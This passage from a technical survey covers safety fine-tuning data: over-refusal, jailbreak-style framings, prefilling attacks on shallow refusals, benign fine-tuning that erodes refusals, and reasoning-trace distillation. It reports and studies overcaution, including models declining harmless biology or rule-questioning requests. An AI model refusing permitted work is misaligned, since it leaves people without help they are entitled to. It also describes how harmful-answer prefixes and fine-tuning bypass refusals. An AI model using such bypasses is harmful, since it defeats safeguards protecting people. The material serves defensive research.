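| Llama 3, Alpaca | 57.2 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3, matched | 21.1 | 1.0 | 59.2 | 8.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5, before training | 3.3 | 0.0 | 10.4 | 90.7 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 43.3 | 30.4 | 99.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5, matched | 15.0 | 0.0 | 51.6 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Training on the small matched set led to far less over-refusal than training on a set almost ninety times its size, but slightly more compliance with harmful requests. Over-refusal was still well above its level before training, although the paper's text says it fell below that level.

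It is strange that a model trained on 22,000 helpful Alpaca answers declined almost every grade-school mathematics problem. Lu and colleagues' models, trained on a similar amount of Alpaca data, declined far fewer of OR-Bench's prompts. Xue and colleagues may have used settings that gave the refusals too much influence, so the advantage of matched data could be smaller in an ordinary mixture. They also detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which misses refusals worded differently.

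A second comparison is more convincing because it changes only how closely the harmless examples match the refused prompts. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless examples from triggers missing one element of the original, most of the benefit disappeared, and Llama declined 54.6% of Koala's requests instead of 21.1%. With the most distant versions, it declined 60.3%. Harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to about 4% in both cases.

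### Harmless prompts framed like attacks

The framing of a prompt can also act as a cue. Jailbreaks are often long and place the request inside role-play or a hypothetical scenario. If every such prompt in the data is paired with a refusal, the model may also refuse harmless requests for fiction and games.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 examples that includes two kinds of harmless prompt. The 50,050 direct ones mention sensitive subjects or contain dangerous-sounding words, as in a question about eliminating bacteria when preparing raw fish. GPT-4 wrote these prompts and GPT-3.5 answered them. Another 78,706 are harmless requests with added framings collected from real users' attempts to get around safety training. Their target responses are helpful too, so the framing alone no longer predicts a refusal. The rest of the dataset is 50,050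 direct harmful prompts and 82,728 harmful prompts framed as attacks, all with refusals.

The developers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples without refusals. For the full mixture they added 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak, and in other runs they left parts of it out. The last two columns show results on new prompts made in the same way as the training data.

| Safety data added | HarmBench, direct harmful (answered) | XSTest, direct harmless (declined) | Attack-like harmful (answered) | Attack-like harmless (declined) |
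|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 8.4% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 8.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Both harmful kinds only | 5.7% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Direct harmful only | 5.0% | 10.4% | 58.2% | 2.0% |
| Attack-like harmful only | 32.1% | 7.2% | 1.0% | 54.8% |

Training on refusals of attack-like prompts made the model refuse more than half of the harmless prompts with similar framing, and adding harmless examples almost eliminated the problem. Training on refusals of direct requests had no such effect. The direct harmless prompts seem to have mattered much less, since leaving out both kinds of harmless prompts raised over-refusal on XSTest by only 1.2 percentage points, or three prompts. The 300,000 general examples may already have covered most of the kinds of prompts in XSTest. The 1.6% in the last column is probably too low for attack-like prompts from other sources,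 because the test prompts came from the same process as the training data.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, used WildJailbreak's prompts but took all the target responses from the model being trained. For Llama 3 8B, which had already been through post-training, the procedure was as follows:

1. Sample 64 responses to each of 5,000 attack-like harmful prompts, and have three judge models label each response by majority vote.
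2. Keep the prompts that produced both harmful and safe responses (2,388 of them), and rank them by their share of harmful responses.
3. Pair each prompt with one of its safe responses, chosen at random.
4. Sample four responses to each of 3,000 attack-like harmless prompts, drop the prompts that the model declined all four times, and use one helpful response to each of the others.
5. Train on the harder half of the harmful prompts, alternating them with harmless ones.

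Gupta and colleagues also trained on the harmful prompts alone, and on a random half instead of the harder half. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows how often each model responded harmfully to WildJailbreak's attack-like harmful prompts and how often it refused harmless ones.

| Training data | 8B: harmful responses | 8B: attack-like harmless declined | 8B: plain harmless declined | 3B: harmful responses | 3B: attack-like harmless declined | 3B: plain harmless declined |
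|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Hard harmful prompts | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Hard harmful and harmless | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random harmful and harmless | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Harmless examples again reduced over-refusal substantially, but it remained above its original level in every case. Choosing the hardest harmful prompts made the models safer but also more likely to refuse harmless prompts that were framed similarly.

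Harmless data may have worked much better for WildJailbreak's developers because they had tens of thousands of attack-like harmless prompts and 300,000 general examples, while Gupta and colleagues used about 1,200 harmless prompts and no general data. The sampling procedure may also have discarded the most useful prompts. The 8B model declined 17.5% of the time on average. If every prompt had been equally likely to be refused, fewer than one in a thousand would have drawn four refusals in a row. About 9% did, so the model declined some prompts consistently, and step 4 removed many of the prompts it most needed to learn to answer. A curator could keep these prompts and take the answers from another model or a person.

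### Refusal that spreads to other topics

Some developers want a model to decline only certain requests within a topic. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decline requests for political propaganda and manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. They generated about 40,000 prompts that the model should decline and instructed the model to refuse them. It failed to refuse about 20% of the prompts when given one attempt at each, but repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.2%.

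After four passes through these refusals, with no harmless examples mixed in, the model declined 84.75% of new prompts of the same kind, up from 9.47%. Its behavior also changed well outside politics. The average rate of unsafe responses on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, while over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. The XSTest result suggests that much of the improvement on the safety benchmarks came from a general tendency to refuse, which those benchmarks alone would not have revealed.

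López-Ávila and colleagues tried three kinds of harmless data. For these examples, the loss penalised departures from the original model's token probabilities, so not all of the training was ordinary SFT.

One kind was 5,000 general prompts from an existing dataset. In a run with a slightly smaller set of refusals, over-refusal on XSTest was 15.2% with the dataset's original responses and 5.2% when Qwen3 wrote the responses itself. Unsafe responses rose modestly. This fits the earlier evidence that training on a model's own responses changes its behaviour less.

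Another kind consisted of 11,955 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They were of 18 types, including figures of speech, words with two meanings, violent verbs applied to objects, historical questions and satire. Training on them sharply reduced over-refusal on XSTest, though several of the types match XSTest's categories. According to the paper's text, there were fewer unsafe responses than with refusals alone, but according to a figure caption, unsafe responses rose from near zero. A rise is more plausible, since they could hardly have fallen further.

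The researchers also wrote pairs of prompts on the same political subject. The harmless prompt in a pair might ask what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy, while the other might ask for a text condemning the agency's enforcement of that policy as malicious. They added about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs. Its refusal rate fell from 32.94% to 4.16% on the harmless prompts and from 91.88% to 87.72% on the others.

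In a longer run that already included general harmless data, adding the harmless halves of the pairs cut over-refusal on the new pairs from 53.0% to 4.6% but left it at 13.2% on XSTest. Like the results for refusal triggers and attack-like prompts, this suggests that harmless data mainly reduce over-refusal on similar prompts. A curator should therefore find out which harmless requests a model declines before collecting more data. The experiment covered one topic and mostly one model, and repeating three of the recipes with another random seed changed XSTest over-refusal by up to eight percentage points.

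### Separating the prompts before safety training

Lu and colleagues tried to reduce the similarity *K* itself. Their method, contrastive refinement, adds a training stage before the usual SFT on general and safety examples. This stage uses 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones. The loss makes the model's internal representations more similar for prompts from the same group and less similar for prompts from different groups, giving more weight to the pairs that are hardest to separate. It is applied at a middle layer, and the later layers stay frozen.

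For comparison, the researchers added the same 250 harmless prompts, with helpful answers, to the SFT data. The table leaves out XSTest because both methods used its prompts for training.

| Base model | Method | OR-Bench declined | PHTest declined | Unsafe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SFT only | 28% | 25% | 28% |
| | Harmless prompts added to SFT | 31% | 25% | 23% |
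| | Contrastive stage, then SFT | 17% | 14% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT only | 66% | 20% | 5% |
| | Harmless prompts added to SFT | 47% | 17% | 5% |
| | Contrastive stage, then SFT | 29% | 9% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | SFT only | 41% | 15% | 7% |
| | Harmless prompts added to SFT | 41% | 15% | 9% |
| | Contrastive stage, then SFT | 15% | 10% | 9% |

The contrastive stage made much better use of the 250 prompts, with little change in safety for the two larger models and an improvement for the smallest. However, Llama's accuracy fell by five points on a test of difficult science questions and by six on OpenBookQA, another science test, though Qwen2.5-7B improved on the difficult questions. A judge model preferred the larger models' answers to those of their SFT-only versions only about 46% of the time.

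This is a weak test of the data remedy, however. The 250 prompts made up about 1% of the SFT data and were not matched to the harmful prompts in it. Xue and colleagues achieved a large effect with about as many matched examples, though with different models and settings. A direct comparison would give both methods the same, larger set of matched pairs. Until someone runs one, adding matched examples to SFT is the simpler choice, because it needs no extra training stage and leaves the loss unchanged. Contrastive refinement also needs pseudo-harmful prompts, so a curator has to collect them either way.

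### When people disagree about the right answer

Production models now rarely decline the harmless prompts in older over-refusal tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six production models in August 2026 and found the older tests close to saturated. Over-refusal persists in specialised fields, however. *RefusalBench* (2026) put 12 harmless biology research prompts to several models five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 declined 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.7%. Twelve prompts are too few for a precise estimate, but these rates are far higher than those on XSTest. The refusals may not be simple training errors, since a developer worried about biological weapons might accept many unnecessary refusals to prevent one dangerous answer.

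For some requests, data cannot settle what the target response should be. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested 18 model configurations on requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models declined 75.4% of these requests. In 57.5% of cases, they engaged with the reasons against the rule and still did not help. The paper treats these refusals as failures of moral reasoning, but a company that does not want its assistant to judge which rules deserve obedience might consider them correct.

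The people who label training data face the same problem. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons annotators disagree about what is safe. They may misunderstand the task, the policy may be vague, or they may hold different values. A ban on offensive language, for example, leaves unclear whether a teacher may quote it. Better instructions can fix a misunderstanding, and a clearer policy can settle the teacher's case, but when values differ, someone has to decide whose view should count. A majority vote treats all three alike and can hide the disagreement from whoever writes the policy.

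People also disagree about whether partial help counts as a refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three authors labelled responses to XSTest's prompts and disagreed on about 11% of them, mostly for this reason.

Contrasting pairs make the policy explicit, because someone has to decide which prompt in each pair the model should answer. That decision is easy for the house and the balloon. It is harder for one of the prompts that López-Ávila and colleagues wanted their model to decline, which asks for a compelling argument that Pakistan's army should be permanently disbanded. A public agency might reasonably want its assistant to decline, while a debating coach would consider the refusal a fault. López-Ávila and colleagues call the boundary a normative choice and argue that developers should be open about where they draw it.

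## How well trained refusals last

A model trained to decline certain requests has to keep declining them when users word them in ways the training data never covered, and after companies fine-tune the released model on their own data.

### The first few tokens

In 2024, refusal training mainly changed the start of a model's response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma the same harmful answers to 330 requests and compared the versions' predictions token by token. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Lin and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in ordinary responses.

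Llama 2's chat version opened 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Most of the protection against harmful answers comes from that opening. Starting the base model's response with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its harmful compliance from 68.6% to 2.1% without any training, because text that begins with a refusal seldom goes on to provide what was refused.

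The loss explains why training stops there. The probability of a harmful answer made of the tokens *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, given a request *x*, is

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(h_2, \dots, h_n \mid x, h_1)$$

The chance of a complete harmful answer is the chance that the response begins with a harmful first token, multiplied by the chance that it then continues to the end. Training can make this product tiny by lowering only the first factor. If the first factor falls from 0.5 to 0.001 and the second stays at 0.4, a complete harmful answer becomes very unlikely, but a response that gets past the first token still has a 40% chance of continuing to the end. Ordinary refusal examples contain no half-written harmful answers, so they don't directly lower the second factor. RL leaves much the same gap, because a model that almost always opens with a refusal rarely produces the bad openings that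 training could penalise.

Qi and colleagues started the Llama 2 chat model's responses with part of a harmful answer. The model went on to give harmful content in 42.1% of cases when they supplied five tokens and in 57.0% when they supplied forty.

### Demonstrations that begin badly and recover

Their remedy was a new kind of refusal example, made up of a harmful request, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer and then a refusal. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model learns to break off a harmful answer without learning to write its opening. In half of the examples *k* was zero, which makes them ordinary refusals, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100.

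The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2's chat version on 256 of these examples, together with Alpaca requests answered by the model itself. The rate of harmful continuations after five tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and the rate after forty tokens fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, though AlpacaEval would be a poor test of over-refusal. The continuation tests closely resemble the training examples, and the gain was smaller elsewhere. For example, one automated attack that alters the request still succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%.

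Later work suggests that models have the information they need to stop a harmful response they have begun. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a response and examined the model's internal activity at that point. The further a harmful response had gone, the easier it was to tell from a harmless one by this activity. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models' safety training as shallow. Its method has the model write an assessment and a decision before it responds, which spreads the effect of training over the assessment instead of concentrating it in the first few words.

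### Requests unlike the training examples

Models trained to refuse harmful requests often comply when the requests are reworded. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, fine-tuned base models on sets of 10,000 examples, half of them about safety. Afterwards, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 complied with 2.7% of AdvBench's plainly worded requests but 34.8% of those in JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks from real use. It complied with 61.0% on WildJailbreak, even though about two thirds of its safety examples came from that dataset. The 4-billion-parameter version complied with 6.0% on WildJailbreak but 25.1% on JailbreakHub, so a model that refuses most requests in one reworded set may still comply with more in another.

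Zbib and colleagues saw the same problem when they switched from Modern Standard Arabic to Arabic written in Latin letters. A curator can add missing wordings, scripts and languages to the data, but only those someone has thought of.

### Why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning on a customer's data can weaken refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

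The rise in harmful compliance depended heavily on the kind of data. In the main experiment, 1,600 examples of general instructions from Alpaca or Dolly raised harmful compliance by a median of 22 points, and programming instructions raised it by 15. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions usually changed it by only a few points, though mathematics raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo 2 13B. Repeating a run with another random seed could change the result by up to 26 points, so a single run is weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

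A fine-tuned model might refuse less because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because the distinction no longer leads to a refusal. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on each original model. They applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. When applied at the end of the user's request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. At the last token before the response, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the other versions.

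The weakened versions therefore still represent harmful and harmless requests differently, but their state just before the first word of a response has moved towards the one for harmless requests. This fits the earlier finding about opening tokens. If refusals depend mainly on how a response begins, training on a dataset in which every response begins helpfully can undo them quickly. The probe's results were less clear on requests from new sources, where the weakened versions kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the response. A probe also cannot show that the shift causes the loss of refusals.

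In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all of Llama 3.1 8B's weights on just 100 Alpaca examples for five passes, which raised its harmful compliance from 6.2% to 75.4%. They also gave copies of the model extra refusal training beforehand, which brought harmful compliance down to 0%. After training on the same 100 examples, it rose to 85.7% in the copy trained on 256 refusals and 59.6% in the copy trained on 10,000. For Qwen2.5 7B, the corresponding figures were 72.4% and 67.5%. Adding more ordinary refusals before release therefore gives little protection against later fine-tuning.

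But these training settings also damaged Llama's general performance. Its MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With LoRA, harmful compliance was only 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000.

Guo and colleagues argue that the model's knowledge of what is harmful remains intact. Part of their evidence is that starting the response with an apology cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in the copy trained on 10,000 refusals. This evidence is weak because a similar opening worked just as well on the base Llama 2, which had no refusal training. Cao and colleagues' probes support the claim better. Both studies used only English data.

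Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model refuse harmless prompts more often. In one case from *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), a model declined every harmful prompt after fine-tuning, but its over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 2.8% to 15.6%. Anyone who fine-tunes a model therefore needs to measure again how often it refuses both harmful and harmless prompts.

### A test with school mathematics

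In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (November 2026), Heimann and Jacob tested whether how tokens are weighted in the loss affects how many refusals survive fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 2,000 GSM8K problems and tested the model on 420 harmful and 350 harmless prompts.

Each GSM8K solution consists of worked steps and a final answer, and the final answers make up only 5.09% of the response tokens. Ordinary SFT therefore gives them about 5% of the weight in the loss. Group-balanced SFT sets the share of each group of tokens *c* with an exponent α:

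$$\text{share}_c = \frac{n_c^{\alpha}}{\sum_k n_k^{\alpha}}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in a group. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary SFT, and setting it to 0 gives the steps and the answers half the weight each. The table shows averages over five runs, in percent.

| Training | Weight on final answers | Harmful prompts declined | Harmless prompts declined | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
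| None | – | 95.5 | 19.8 | 58.2 |
| Ordinary SFT (α = 1) | 5 | 81.0 | 7.3 | 68.4 |
| α = 0.5 | 19 | 82.9 | 7.8 | 67.8 |
| α = 0 | 50 | 85.7 | 10.2 | 67.4 |
| α = −0.5 | 81 | 89.2 | 11.3 | 64.8 |

Ordinary SFT reduced refusals of harmful prompts by 14.5 points and over-refusal by 12.5 points. The model mostly became less likely to refuse any prompt, and its ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones hardly changed. Equal weighting recovered about a third of the lost refusals but lowered accuracy by one point, and it helped in all five runs. With α at −0.5, the model kept more refusals, perhaps partly because it learned less mathematics.

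Equal weighting suits data with a short answer inside a long text, but such data is often not the most damaging to refusals. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still declined 97.8% of harmful prompts after training on GSM8K, but only 49.6% after training on Alpaca. In Alpaca, most of each response is the content to be learned, so equal weighting would shift emphasis to the surrounding boilerplate.

### Remedies during and after later fine-tuning

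Adding refusal examples to the later fine-tuning data is the simplest remedy, and a few may be enough. Guo and colleagues brought harmful compliance back to 0% with 10 safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. However, they checked the repaired models only on general benchmarks, which don't measure over-refusal. Training on refusals alone can make a model decline almost everything, so the added data should also include helpful answers to harmless prompts that look harmful.

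Screening the later data for harmful examples is essential. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's harmful compliance from 1.5% to 88.9%. Training on bad responses can also cause emergent misalignment. Screening harmless data is less effective. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. For the copy of Llama trained on 256 refusals, harmful compliance was 54.2% with the first method's examples and 61.8% with the second's, compared with 83.0% with random examples. For the copy trained on 10,000 refusals, the second method's examples led to more harmful compliance than random ones (70.6% against 63.4%).

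Changing the training procedure can protect refusals without removing any data. Qi and colleagues modified the loss to limit how much fine-tuning changes the model's predictions for the first five response tokens. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 to summarise conversations, harmful compliance rose to 23.4% with ordinary SFT but only to 3.2% with the modified loss, and the summaries were almost as good. On GSM8K, accuracy was 37.4% with the modified loss, compared with 41.7% with ordinary SFT, which had done little harm to refusals on that task.

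*RefusalGuard* (2026) keeps the internal representations linked to refusals stable during fine-tuning. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) tested another defence on harmful data. Across five models, ordinary fine-tuning cut the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. With the defence, the probability was 0.34–0.77, though a response that opens with a refusal can still be unsafe.

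A developer that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can impose all of these measures. Once it has published the weights, whoever downloads the model has to apply the measures, and that person may not know that refusals can erode or may want to remove them.

### Safety data before SFT

The original developer always controls the training before release. Recovery examples help somewhat at this stage. Llama 2 lost fewer refusals to later harmless fine-tuning after training on them, though harmful fine-tuning could still break it. Zhao and colleagues placed safety data earlier, in a stage between pretraining and SFT:

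1. Collect about 185,000 prompts, 23% of them harmful.
2. Have the base model write a short document about each prompt, covering the task, relevant knowledge, possible consequences and the best way to respond.
3. Have it write a reasoning trace and an answer based on the document.
4. Filter the documents and traces with a judge model.
5. Train the base model on what remains, about 200 million tokens, with the loss on every token.

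They then fine-tuned the models on 10,000 examples, of which either half or none were about safety. For comparison, they did the same with untreated base models and with models first trained on data from two earlier projects, Safety Pretraining (about 2.7 billion tokens) and Alignment Pretraining (about 1.3 billion). Each cell shows average harmful compliance in percent, first after SFT with half safety data and then with none.

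| Training before SFT | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added stage | 17.2 / 26.3 | 10.8 / 13.6 | 12.6 / 11.6 |
| Safety Pretraining data | 12.4 / 37.1 | 7.7 / 17.3 | 5.0 / 15.9 |
| Alignment Pretraining data | 12.3 / 28.0 | 7.3 / 14.5 | 4.6 / 18.0 |
| Safety mid-training | 8.9 / 11.2 | 5.5 / 7.6 | 3.4 / 5.1 |

Early placement alone did not make refusals last. Both rival datasets helped when SFT included safety data, but when it didn't, models trained on them did worse than models with no added stage. Safety mid-training kept most of its benefit even without safety data in SFT. It also narrowed the gap between plain and reworded requests. After SFT with half safety data, the 8-billion-parameter model complied with 2.7% of JailbreakHub's requests instead of 34.8%.

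The stress test was gentler than fine-tuning on many customers' datasets would be. Its SFT data contained no safety prompts, but a system message described a "helpful and safe" assistant that considers the consequences of its response, and the reasoning traces followed the same pattern as those in mid-training. The mid-trained models also learned from their own traces, which tends to change a model less. When the traces came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead, the largest model's average harmful compliance across three SFT mixtures was 6.7% rather than 3.9%. That was still well below the 12.6% of a base model trained on Claude's traces without mid-training.

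It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from timing. When Zhao and colleagues used the mid-training traces as ordinary SFT data for the 4-billion-parameter base model, harmful compliance was 22.8%, compared with 7.5% when they used the same traces for mid-training with no SFT afterwards. Both runs started from the same base model, so the difference may come from training details, such as whether the loss covers the prompt.

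The protection extended to RL. Zhao and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter models with RL on 5,000 prompts, with and without safety prompts and rewards. Leaving out the safety prompts and rewards lowered the safety score by 13.2 points for the model without mid-training and by 1.4 for the mid-trained model. All of this later training used harmless data, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters, so the results do not establish that mid-training would protect larger models or models deliberately fine-tuned on harmful examples.

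## What training on reasoning traces does for ability

Developers train on reasoning traces mostly to make models better at mathematics, programming and science, though Zhao and colleagues used them to make refusals last. Raschka (2026) notes in *Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up* that nearly all current language models reason before answering or offer a mode in which they do.

### How much of the working to include

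A demonstration can contain all, some or none of the working behind an answer. Here are four ways to answer "What is 17 × 24?"

| Kind of demonstration | Target response |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 408 |
| Short explanation | 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the answer is 408. |
| Full trace | 24 is close to 25, and 17 × 25 = 425. Take away 17 to get 408. Let me check: 10 × 24 = 240, 7 × 24 = 168, and 240 + 168 = 408. Yes. The answer is 408. |
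| Summary of the trace | Rounded 24 up to 25, corrected the result and checked it another way. The answer is 408. |

Developers can also mix demonstrations with and without traces, using a signal in the prompt to indicate which kind of reply to give. Users can then turn reasoning on for hard problems and off for simple ones.

*Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) compared training on full traces, shortened traces and bare answers. Two large teachers each wrote about 283,000 traces that reached the right answer, on questions in mathematics, science, medicine and common sense. Two other models then shortened the traces to 9–21% of their original length, keeping the main steps. The table shows the percentage accuracy of students trained with LoRA on data from one of the teachers, Qwen3.5-397B.

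| Student | Full traces | Shortened by Llama 70B | Shortened by Ministral 14B | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.8 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 78.1 |

Full traces gave the highest accuracy for every student and both teachers. Shortened traces cut the number of training tokens to between 12% and 30% of the full-trace total, and made the students' own reasoning 3 to 19 times shorter. A company that serves millions of simple requests might accept losing three points of accuracy to save that many tokens.

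Training on answers alone gave the worst results, and it failed badly when Griot and colleagues updated all the weights. The 9-billion-parameter student then scored 55.0%, and almost all its responses ran until they hit the 8,192-token limit. Part of its low score therefore comes from failing to stop rather than from being unable to solve the questions.

### How developers build a trace dataset

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, followed the usual steps to build a set of 20,480 mathematics examples:

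1. Choose problems with known answers, in this case from the public collection OpenR1-Math-220k.
2. Have a teacher, Qwen3-32B, write several responses to each problem. Each response contains a trace, a step-by-step summary and an answer.
3. Compare the final answers with the known ones by program, and discard the responses that got them wrong.
4. Remove unsuitable traces. Ren and colleagues capped responses at 16,384 tokens, and some developers also drop traces that are hard to read or switch between languages.
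5. Train on the rest with the ordinary SFT loss, here for eight passes.

The third step makes the dataset easier because it removes problems the teacher can't solve. Griot and colleagues' Qwen teacher solved 99.0% of the problems in MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic questions, but only 68.2% of those in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The traces for the science questions were also more than ten times as long. A curator who wants hard problems in the final set therefore has to start with more of them and give the teacher more attempts.

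### DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models

The Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero with RL directly from a base model, without demonstrations. R1-Zero learned to check and reconsider its own work, but its outputs were hard to read and mixed languages, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). For DeepSeek-R1, the developers therefore began with a cold start, fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand long traces before RL. The cold start was also meant to avoid instability early in RL, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). The developers also found that it improved performance over R1-Zero.

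The RL stage that followed included a reward for keeping the trace in one language, measured as the share of its words in that language. After this stage converged, the developers sampled new responses from the model and kept about 600,000 correct reasoning examples. They added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and role-play, and used the combined set for another round of SFT. A final round of RL covered helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

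*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek then used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune existing Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. These distilled models were not trained with RL, yet they did better than the small models that DeepSeek tried to train directly with RL. RL can only reward solutions that a model finds for itself, and a small model probably finds too few on hard problems.

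Two other projects from 2025, s1 and LIMO, went to the opposite extreme and used only about a thousand examples each, built on hard problems that the researchers had carefully picked. Both improved their models' reasoning, which suggested that a strong base model needs few traces, much as LIMA had suggested for chat. This did not hold for every model. In the OpenDataArena comparison, Llama 3.1 performed worse after training on LIMO.

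### The OpenThoughts experiments

In *OpenThoughts* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Guha, Marten and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to test the steps of building a trace dataset one at a time. For most comparisons, they made datasets of 31,600 examples that differed in a single choice, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each and averaged its scores on eight mathematics, programming and science benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the responses, except in comparisons of teacher models. The table gives some of the results.

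| Choice | Option | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of programming questions | Best source only | 39.9 |
| | Best 2 | 41.3 |
| | Best 4 | 38.6 |
| | Best 16 | 36.4 |
| Filter for mathematics responses | Random half | 41.6 |
| | English only | 41.1 |
| | Judged correct by a GPT model | 40.0 |
| | No long paragraphs | 38.0 |
| | No filter, twice as many examples | 41.9 |
| Teacher for mathematics | QwQ-32B | 44.2 |
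| | DeepSeek-R1 | 41.6 |
| | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 30.6 |

Scores differed by 17.2 points between the best and worst of the 27 sources of programming questions. Questions written by models did about as well as questions written by people. Using more than two sources made the results worse, but the researchers added sources in order from best to worst, so this does not show that variety is harmful. The benchmarks also covered only the three subjects in the data, and a general assistant would need a wider range.

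Selecting hard questions helped. For programming, the best method was to keep the questions that a language model rated most difficult. For mathematics and science, the best method was to keep questions that a model answered at length. These filters improved on random selection by 4% in mathematics and 6% in programming.

Good questions are scarce, but a curator can collect several responses to each one. In science, a model trained on up to 16 responses per question scored 36.2, slightly above the 35.0 for a model trained on a dataset of the same size with one response per question. A dataset can therefore contain many times more examples than questions.

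Surprisingly, checking the answers did not help. The GPT model that judged them may have made mistakes, and the check may have removed many of the hardest problems, where even a failed attempt can contain a lot of good reasoning. Removing responses with long paragraphs lowered the programming score from 14.9 to 5.7.

QwQ-32B was the best teacher. Its traces made better training data for both mathematics and programming than DeepSeek-R1's, even though DeepSeek-R1 scored 8 to 23 points higher on three of the benchmarks. A curator can identify the best teacher only by training a student on a sample of traces from each candidate.

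Guha and colleagues then built a dataset of 1.2 million examples, 850,000 of them in mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it averaged 55.3 on twelve benchmarks. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, which started from a different version of Qwen, averaged 42.9. At every size they tested, their data also did better than s1 and LIMO. Scores kept rising with the number of examples, so the small datasets had not reached the limit of what SFT on traces can do.

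### When the gains reach other subjects

Ren and colleagues reproduced the earlier finding behind the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", then showed that it depended on how long they trained. After one pass through their mathematics traces, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model was much better at mathematics, but it had gained little in programming and science and was worse at following instructions. With more training, most of these scores recovered and ended above the base model's. The table shows percentage scores after eight passes for this dataset and three others of about the same size. AIME is a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

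| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
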